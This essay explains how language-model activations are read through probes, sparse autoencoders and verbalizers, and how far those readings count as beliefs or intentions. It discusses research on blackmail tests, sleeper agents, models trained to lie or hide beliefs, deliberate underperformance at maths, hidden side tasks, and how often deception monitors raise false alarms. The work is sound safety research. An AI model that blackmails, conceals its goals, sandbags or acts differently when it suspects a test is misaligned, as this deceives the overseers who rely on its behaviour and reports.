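# How reliably a model's activations can be read as its thoughts

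## What activations are and how they are read

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. As it turns input text into output, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and some of their methods now produce plain-English claims about what a model believes, suspects or intends. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these claims.

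One of these claims comes from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a simulated scenario in which the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and it mentioned no suspicion in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then fed activations from the same run to a tool that turns them into sentences, and its output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

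That sentence matters to how we interpret the refusal. If Opus 4.6 declined because it took the scenario for a test, its good conduct is weak evidence about what it would do with a real engineer and a real affair. But a second network, not Opus 4.6, wrote the sentence from a list of numbers. "Thought" here means content that the model is computing with, and leaves aside whether there is anything it is like to be the model. Whether the sentence reports a thought even in this modest sense depends on what the numbers are and how the tool turns them into English.

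### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a running list, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

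h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part mostly moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately, transforming what is there and often retrieving stored facts. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token.

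An activation is the list of numbers, usually several thousand long, at one layer and one token position. A 34-layer model reading 100 tokens produces 3,400 activations, so a researcher has to choose which to read. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained and evaluated read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The logit lens is the easiest way to see how activations change from layer to layer, and probably the crudest reading method. It applies the model's final scoring step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, gives an example with Gemma 3, a small open model, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top-scoring tokens are filler such as "been" and "not". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear, and at layer 29, "eight"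 does. "Spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it looks like an intermediate step, which is the kind of thing people hope to find when they read activations.

Activations also hold information the model doesn't immediately need. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a sentence beginning "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model has already recalled basketball and Chicago, before any word has made a sport or a city relevant. A reading of "Chicago" at that token would correctly describe what the activations contain but tell us little about what the model was going to do.

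### Concepts as directions

Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, an activation's several thousand numbers fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where distances and angles still apply. Most reading methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the model represents French. The dot product measures how far along the direction the activation lies. It is calculated by multiplying the activation and the direction number by number and adding up the results.

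Researchers look for concepts along directions rather than in single numbers in the list because no operation in the residual stream gives the individual numbers a special role, so a concept can lie along any direction. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. Thousands of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, but when there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be exactly at right angles, and a measurement along one may pick up a little of the others.

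Nanda argues that stable directions should exist because many parts of a network may need to write a concept such as "basketball" and many others may need to read it. A shared format removes the need for a separate one between each pair, much as common interfaces do in well-organised software. He notes that this reasoning doesn't apply when only one part writes a concept and only one part reads it, since those two could use a format found nowhere else in the network. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are linear directions as a useful approximation. They cite successes in detecting and altering concepts along single directions, but also cases in which models represent things in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways that no single direction captures.

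### The linear probe, worked by hand

Given labelled examples, finding a candidate direction takes very little machinery. A linear probe is a classifier that computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is their dot product and b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, usually zero, the probe answers yes.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a researcher wanted to tell staged scenarios from ordinary requests. The researcher runs two texts of each kind through the model and records an activation for each. The simplest way to get w is to subtract the average activation of the ordinary texts from that of the staged texts. The staged texts below average (3, 1, 1) and the ordinary ones (1, 2, 2), so w = (2, −1, −1). The dot products of these averages with w are 4 and −2. Their midpoint is 1, so setting b = −1 moves it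 to zero.

| Text | Activation h | w·h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, first | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Staged, second | (4, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary, first | (0, 1, 2) | −3 | −4 |
| Ordinary, second | (2, 3, 2) | −1 | −2 |

The probe classifies all four examples correctly, but this is almost no evidence that it will work on new ones. With several thousand weights and only a few hundred examples, some choice of w will nearly always separate the two groups, even if the labels were assigned at random. Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used to choose w and b, is the figure that matters. For example, a new staged text with activation (3, 2, 1) scores 6 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe correctly classifies it as staged. A new ordinary text with activation (2, 0, 2) scores 4 − 0 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe wrongly classifies it as staged too.

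Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. If three held-out staged texts score 4, 2 and −1, and three ordinary ones score 1, −3 and −4, a threshold of zero gives a true positive rate of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/3. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm, while lowering it to −2 lets the probe catch every staged text but keeps the false alarm.

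Since the threshold is a choice, researchers often report a number that does not depend on it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked real case scores higher than a randomly picked case of the other kind, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the staged text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a staged and an ordinary text, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

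Real probes can do much better than that. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and others built in 2024 for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its direction was also a difference of two averages, taken from dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. None of these dialogues needed to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The detector spotted triggered behaviour with an AUROC of over 99%.

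A probe with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 100,000 conversations are real cases, a probe that detects 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate will flag 90 real cases and 999 other conversations, so about one flag in twelve will be correct.

### Sparse autoencoders, verbalizers and the J-lens

A probe answers only the question its labels pose. Three other methods let a researcher look without settling on the concept beforehand.

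A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. Each direction is called a feature, and a person or another language model names it afterwards by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

A verbalizer is a language model trained to take in another model's activation and describe it in sentences. The tool in the blackmail case is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer trained alongside a second model that learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

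*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words. The J-space is the set of representations that combine a few of these directions.

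### Where a reading can fall short

Any of these methods can be wrong. If every staged scenario in a probe's training set mentioned an engineer called Kyle, w might track mentions of Kyle. Given a prompt for a couplet about a carrot, the NLA for Opus 4.6, a verbalizer, produced a false statement that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the prompt, but no such check exists for a claim about suspicion because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the model's true belief. Barez and colleagues also warn that a verbalizer may infer the original text from the activation and then draw its own conclusions from that text. The verbalizer in the blackmail case started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could perhaps have recognised a contrived plot about Kyle and added the remark about a constructed scenario itself.

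A correct reading may still cover only part of what is in an activation. The usual measure of coverage is variance explained, which is 0 for a method that always guesses the average activation and 1 for one that rebuilds every activation exactly. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reach 0.6 to 0.8. *J-Space* reports that, in the layers Gurnee and colleagues measured, the J-space explains at most about 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. A small share of the variance could still hold what matters most. But when coverage is partial, the absence of something from a reading is weaker evidence that it is absent from the activation. If the tool had returned nothing about tests in the blackmail case, the suspicion of being tested could still have been in the part it failed to rebuild.

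The third difficulty is that an activation can carry information that no later step of the computation uses, such as "Chicago" in a sentence that turns out to be about sport. A probe finds this unused information as readily as the information that decides the answer, so even an accurate and fairly complete reading doesn't show which information the model used. Opus 4.6 may well have represented the scenario's resemblance to a test and declined for unrelated reasons. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction that represents this resemblance while the model is running and seeing whether the answer changes.

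People differ in how much weight they give these problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, states flatly that activations "encode Claude's thoughts", as neural activity in a human brain encodes a person's thoughts. It is more guarded about the readings, and warns that NLA explanations can be wrong. Anthropic says its researchers look for recurring themes, give less weight to single claims, and try to confirm their findings independently.

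Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives some access to it. He expects it to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there, so he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour and then test them by other means. He is more positive about probes, the simplest of these tools, and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that he still sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

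In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues took a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and trained a simple probe on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance. This means that a probe can succeed where there is no learned concept to find, though it doesn't make probes worthless, because random weights still pass along some information about the input words. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every reading as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and run the same analysis on a randomised network before claiming to have found anything in a trained one.

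## What a reading must show to count as a thought

Méloux and colleagues' success with a random network illustrates a general result in information theory. A model computes its activations from its input text, so they can't contain more information about a property than the text does, and in principle they nearly always contain just as much. It is therefore a weak result that some decoder can recover a property from activations. Several philosophers have tried to specify what else a reading must show before it is fair to say "the model thinks so".

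### Information that was already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured what an activation R reveals about a label T by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before knowing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the statements in a collection are true and half are false, H(T) is 1 bit, and activations that determine every label carry that full bit of information.

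The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing a message cannot add information to it. If S is the text and f(S) stands for the activations the model computes from it, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

Pimentel and colleagues then showed that the reverse inequality also holds if no two texts produce the same activations. In that case, some function g can turn the activations back into the text, and applying the original inequality to g gives I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; S), so the two quantities must be equal. They argue that the assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible activations, though this ignores the limited precision of real computers. They worked with BERT, an older language model, but the proof holds for any model that meets the assumption.

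The words of "Lyon is the capital of France", together with the facts about France, determine that the statement is false. If that is enough for activations to contain the information that it is false, then even the activations of a model that has learned no geography contain it. A probe that could recover the sentence from those activations and stored the capital of each country would classify every such statement correctly, but all the geographic knowledge would be in the probe.

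In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German watching the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine the brain's responses to various letter sequences to find a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, even though the person doesn't know which words are verbs. Goedecke compares this to claiming that a row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because one can pick out the prime-numbered positions. Verbalizers are language models, so like the mind-reader they bring a great deal of their own knowledge to the decoding.

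Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the activations. However, their experiments suggest that how easily information can be extracted matters as well as how much there is. They compared BERT's activations with a control that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In theory, the activations must carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the control does. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower than for the control, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning the decoding from limited data. They recommended that researchers study how easily a decoder can extract information, but offered no way to measure this.

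*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be recovered from activations. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob enough information to recover the labels. A short message is enough if the labels lie along a simple direction. The message is longer if the decoder starts out knowing no geography and has to learn it first. *Use and usability* (2026), on representation in brains and machines, makes the related proposal that information should count only if it can reach other parts of the system in a format they could use.

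Using only simple probes makes it less likely that a probe computes the information itself. But it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, since a simple probe may also extract "Chicago" at the token "Jordan" whether or not the model uses it.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions under which activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. For example, a researcher might label a direction, again computed as the difference of two averages, "this statement is false". The Lyon statement scores high on it and "Paris is the capital of France" low.

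The direction meets the information condition, which is the easy one, if a probe built on that direction classifies held-out statements well. Harding points out that a single activation carries no information on its own. A score of 4 means "false" only because of where the activations for many other statements fall along the same direction.

To test whether the model uses the information about truth in an activation, the researcher erases that information, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the model gets worse at judging truth. Suppose the model is asked whether the Lyon statement is true or false, and it puts 98% on "False" and 2% on "True". If the split became even after the erasure, that would suggest the model had relied on the direction. If the model began answering in French, the erasure probably damaged something else. The researcher can also check tasks where truth is irrelevant,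 such as copying the sentence in capitals, because performance on them should not drop.

Nobody knows how the later layers decode truth, if they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A proper erasure lowers the confidence of every probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, and leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Experiments can test only some of these probes and some of the other properties, so their support for a claim about representation is a matter of degree.

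The condition about error is needed because information, in the philosophers' sense, is never false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong. Similarly, a model might wrongly call "Canberra is the capital of Australia" false. If the direction represents falsity and caused the mistake, the activation should lie on the "false" side, and moving it to the "true" side should correct the answer. Harding distinguishes this from a pattern of activations that carries no information about truth and so cannot misrepresent it.

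*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition as Harding but leaves out this last condition, misrepresentation. Its argument is that a mostly inaccurate representation can still serve a system well on a particular task, so error alone doesn't explain failure. Error can still be part of an explanation, as an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows. A small network must work out, as an intermediate step, whether two faces show the same expression. If it treats two different expressions as the same, that may help explain why its final answer is wrong.

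A direction can meet all three conditions while it remains unclear what it represents. For example, most false statements in a training set are also ones that most people would deny, so a direction could represent either falsity or common denial. If no intervention can change one of these properties without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

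### When a truth direction amounts to belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four requirements for calling an internal marker of truth a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A direction in activation space can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the "false" direction should mostly separate false statements from true ones on subjects the model can be expected to know. People who interpret an unknown language start in the same way, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious matters such as whether it is raining. But such a test can only use settled facts, and among these, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a direction that tracked one of those properties instead of truth would also pass.

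Coherence means that a reading should put a statement and its negation on opposite sides of the line between true and false, score rewordings alike, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that is confident it is even should be equally confident that it isn't odd. Some published truth probes failed even on added negations. But passing wouldn't prove much, since a reading that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

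Uniformity requires the same direction to work for cities, numbers and job applicants. This requirement is partly for our convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model might track truth differently in different domains and still have beliefs in some sense, but success on cities would then give no reason to trust a reading about anything else. Safety researchers mostly want readings on questions they can't already answer, so they depend heavily on uniformity. Some weak evidence already counts against it, since the truth direction seems to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

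Use is the requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein share most directly with Harding. In their example, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along a direction towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, that direction probably functions partly as a belief. Predictions about beliefs are rarely this clear. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is trying to do. For example, a model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

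### Mention, belief and intention

A "false" direction that passed all these tests would show how the model rates statements for truth, but not what it wants or plans. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should aim to read propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or intending to make it true. He notes that reading concepts is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Reading a whole proposition is not enough either, because a model could believe it, have it as a goal, assign it a probability or suppose it for the sake of argument.

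Supposition already makes the "false" direction hard to interpret. A model writing a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France has to reason as if that were true. If the direction reads "true" halfway through the novel, the model doesn't necessarily believe that Lyon is the capital.

Chalmers's long-term goal is what he calls thought logging, a running list of a system's attitudes, which he expects to take decades to achieve. In his toy example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Activations would supply only the attitudes that are active at the time. A model still holds beliefs it isn't using, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but those beliefs are in its weights.

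Suppose a researcher finds that a direction labelled "deception" is strongly active while a model summarises a court case about an accountant who hid losses from investors. The direction could be tracking any of several things.

| What the direction tracks | In this case | What should change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| A topic mentioned | The text is about deception | A different subject |
| A proposition considered | Whether the accountant misled the investors | A different question |
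| A proposition believed | That he did mislead them | Evidence that he told them everything |
| An intention | The model is going to mislead its user | A different plan, with the same text |
| A judgement of a past act | The model's previous answer was misleading | A different previous answer |

The text alone can explain the activity in the first three rows. Suppose the model intends to mislead its user in one run out of a hundred. If the direction is active in 95% of the runs with that intention and 95% of the runs without it, because the court case activates it either way, then the chance of intent is still 1% when the direction is active. If it were active in only 90% of the runs without the intention, the chance would rise to about 1.05%. Activity in a "deception" direction on text about fraud is therefore little or no evidence of intent, however accurately the direction picks out deception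 as a subject.

Better evidence would come from holding the text fixed and comparing runs in which the model misleads its user with runs in which it doesn't. A probe should also identify who is deceiving whom. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and others that find names and countries in a model's activations and then work out which belong together, giving outputs such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A comparable probe for deception would have to distinguish "the accountant deceives the investors" from "I deceive the user". Even if it found the second, the model might only be considering that proposition. On the principle Chalmers uses to identify goals, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. So a "deception" direction that represented an intention to deceive should also be active before misleading answers on ordinary topics such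 as gardening, and removing it should make those answers more honest.

Few current methods meet this standard. Training a probe for goals requires examples in which someone already knows the model's goals, and these are much harder to find than true and false statements. Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples, but their features mostly correspond to concepts, and some correspond to no thought at all. For example, researchers found a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, that is active when the model flatters people, but as Chalmers says, one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

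Verbalizers can also add an attitude that the activation lacks, because an English sentence has to express one. "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" reads as the model's suspicion about its own situation. The activation could have contained something looser, perhaps only the idea of contrived stories, and the verbalizer would still have had to produce a sentence with a subject and a verb.

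### Whether "thought" is the right word

Many people who work on these methods talk as if models have thoughts that can be found. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that researchers have not been able to catch models "thinking power-hungry, deceitful thoughts". This assumes that a model could have such thoughts and that a good enough instrument would show them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a related view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. In the philosophy of mind, Jerry Fodor similarly held that beliefs correspond to physical entities in the brain.

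Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett asked for less. They thought we could justifiably attribute beliefs if doing so predicted behaviour well enough, whether or not each belief corresponded to a separate entity. Goedecke applies this view to AI and thinks we should be more willing to say that models have beliefs and personalities. He also thinks that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is useful for prediction, and that nobody should trust one without boosting or reducing it to see what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no inner representation, but they still look inside models because a model's behaviour is weaker evidence of its beliefs than a person's. For example, we can't learn what a model believes by offering it bets when it has no use for the winnings. And in a case like the blackmail test, we would expect the same refusal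 whether the model suspected a test or objected to blackmail, so we can't tell which explanation is right from its behaviour alone.

A third group thinks words like "belief" are the wrong vocabulary. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace "belief" with better concepts, and one could expect the same of AI research. Harding takes seriously the possibility that models don't have the kind of representations we look for, and that the only correct explanations are either about points in a high-dimensional space or about which inputs lead to which outputs. Other sceptics say that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we still track the truth about many things because doing so helps us survive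 and reproduce.

Chalmers would keep the vocabulary but use it more loosely. In a broad enough sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, without our having to credit it with a mind. A purely algorithmic explanation might predict a model's actions better, but he thinks it would be hard for people to follow and would leave out the model's reasons. This reply seems adequate for most of what safety researchers want to know. But it makes the word "thought" mean less, and readers told that a model "thought about deceiving" someone will usually assume it did more than a thermostat could.

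### Which errors count against a reading

A correct reading of one of a model's beliefs will sometimes mispredict its output, because the output also depends on the model's goals and other beliefs. An error rate above zero therefore doesn't refute the reading. We are often wrong about what other people will do, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the shop closes at six may still arrive at half past six because she lost track of time.

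The pattern of a probe's errors is more informative than its accuracy. Suppose two "false" probes each classify 900 of 1,000 statements correctly. One gets 100 obscure claims on many different subjects wrong, while the other gets all 100 statements that contain "not" wrong. We would expect the second probe's errors if it were reading something like "this sounds like a familiar fact", so they count heavily against its label.

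A probe can appear wrong because it has correctly read a mistaken model. If the model represents the Canberra statement as false, a probe that outputs "false" is right about the model but loses a point when a researcher scores it against the facts. If the probe outputs "true" while the model keeps answering "false", either the model represents something that its answers don't express or the correct answer comes from the probe itself. A researcher should be suspicious of a probe that scores perfectly on questions the model gets wrong.

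Inconsistent readings can also come from either the model or the probe. Chalmers suggests that a model which gives the same wrong answer every time has a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording may have no definite belief to read, an in-between state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes in people. A probe is working correctly if its verdict changes along with such a model's answers. But if the verdict changes across rewordings while the model's answers stay the same, the probe is probably responding to the wording.

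The case for a reading would be weakest if changing the direction didn't change the model's behaviour, even on questions that depend on whether the statement is true. That would suggest that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, however well the probe predicts. It wouldn't quite prove this because, as Harding warns, later layers may reach the same answer another way, which would hide the effect of the change.

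## How well probes predict, and what else could explain their accuracy

### Truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that a classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that probes of this kind failed on negated statements such as "Lyon is not the capital of France".

A toy example shows how a probe can be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city in the statement is the country's capital and −2 if it isn't, whatever the statement claims. The probe's weights are again the difference of two averages.

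| Statement | Activation | Score after training on the plain statements | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Training the probe on the two plain statements gives weights of (2, 4), so it relies mostly on whether the city and country match. It therefore gets both negated statements wrong. Training it on all four statements gives weights of (2, 0), because the second number now averages zero among the true statements and among the false ones.

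Bürger and colleagues made this kind of repair in 2024. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repaired probe learns from affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations. The repair handles negation, but many other properties also tend to accompany truth, and the training data has to remove each of those correlations separately.

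### From false statements to lies

Models often say false things by mistake, but safety researchers mostly want to detect when a model says something it believes is false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one of the best-known probes for this. They placed true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at each token of the statement. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

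*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated this work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. This matters to anyone planning to use the probe, although the correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Detectors did worse when tested on a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes lies that a prompt asks for and lies that a model learned to tell through training. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors scored close to chance in many of its settings. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

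Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They tested four detectors, including two probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with prompts that encouraged either lying or honesty. The rank correlations between a model's capability and the detectors' performance were between 0.41 and 0.71. So greater capability alone probably doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues had found that probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least for lies that a prompt asks for.

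### Whether the answers are really lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we lack the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector, namely ones we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A bad score may therefore be due to a faulty detector or to wrong labels.

Cooney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained to claim the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault they want to study. For most families, they found limited evidence of a belief that contradicts what the model says.

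They therefore trained 13 new model organisms whose hidden beliefs show in their written reasoning. One of these believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly, it said that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is evidence, independent of any probe, that the denial is a lie.

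On these 13 models, two older detectors had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on answers to the question "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours that method because the team had chosen models whose reasoning reveals the belief. This bias is hard to avoid because researchers can't confirm a hidden belief without already having some way to detect it, so they can't test a probe on beliefs that leave no other trace.

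### Larger models and more training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, the largest collection so far. In nearly all of them, the false statement contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a particular model believes. Some of the probes are small neural networks that combine activations from six layers and many tokens, which makes them far more flexible than a single weighted sum.

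The researchers tested these probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated scenarios in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) works on an ordinary task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best AUROC was 0.987.

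The same group then returned to seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, added an eighth, and asked each model about its hidden goal. Their probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Its AUROC was lower on the two that conceal the user's gender (0.81 and 0.83) and on the one that deliberately underperforms at maths (0.63).

These results look hard to reconcile with balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65. The richer training data and more flexible probes probably account for some of the difference, and the choice of measure may account for more. If fine-tuning a model raised every probe score by 5, lies would still rank above honest answers and the AUROC wouldn't change. But every answer might then score above the old threshold, which would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise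 from the model's written reasoning, and these may be the clearer cases.

They argue that the probe may even have been right about the maths model, because the model might not have believed that it had the hidden goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, and a verbalizer's output also supported this explanation. It could well be correct, but one can excuse any missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, so the strength of the explanation depends on evidence that doesn't come from the probe.

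### What a detection rate means when deception is rare

Bayes' rule is the general form of the earlier calculation in which most flags were false alarms. It gives the chance that a flagged answer really is deceptive:

P(deceptive | flag) = (TPR × r) / (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r))

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and r is the base rate, the share of all answers that are deceptive. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive and the false positive rate is 1%, as before, a probe with a 95% true positive rate flags 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

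Even if the probe caught all 100 lies, the share of correct flags would still be about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of what it was.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate. If the 18.9% and 1% rates held for the 100,000 answers, the probe would flag about 19 answers correctly and 999 incorrectly.

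False positives are a bigger problem for agents because a monitor checks them at every step. With a 1% false positive rate per step and independent errors, an honest run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

A probe like this can still save a lot of work. A reviewer who reads the 1,094 flagged answers finds 95 of the 100 deceptive ones without looking at the other 98,906. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the answers flagged by both would be deceptive. But two probes that respond to the same confound will raise many of the same false alarms, so the second adds little.

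### Random labels and memorised words

A probe may be accurate because it has memorised which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this, called a control task. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it with probes for properties such as parts of speech. They give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Because these labels follow no grammatical pattern, a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words.

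Selectivity is the probe's score on held-out data for the real task minus its score for the control task. Suppose one probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while another gets 90% and 55%. The first has a selectivity of 5 percentage points and the second 35, so the second is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

As a control for a truth probe, a researcher could give each city a random label. But if the test statements contain only cities that weren't in the training data, memorising cities doesn't help, so the control score should be at chance even if the probe can memorise.

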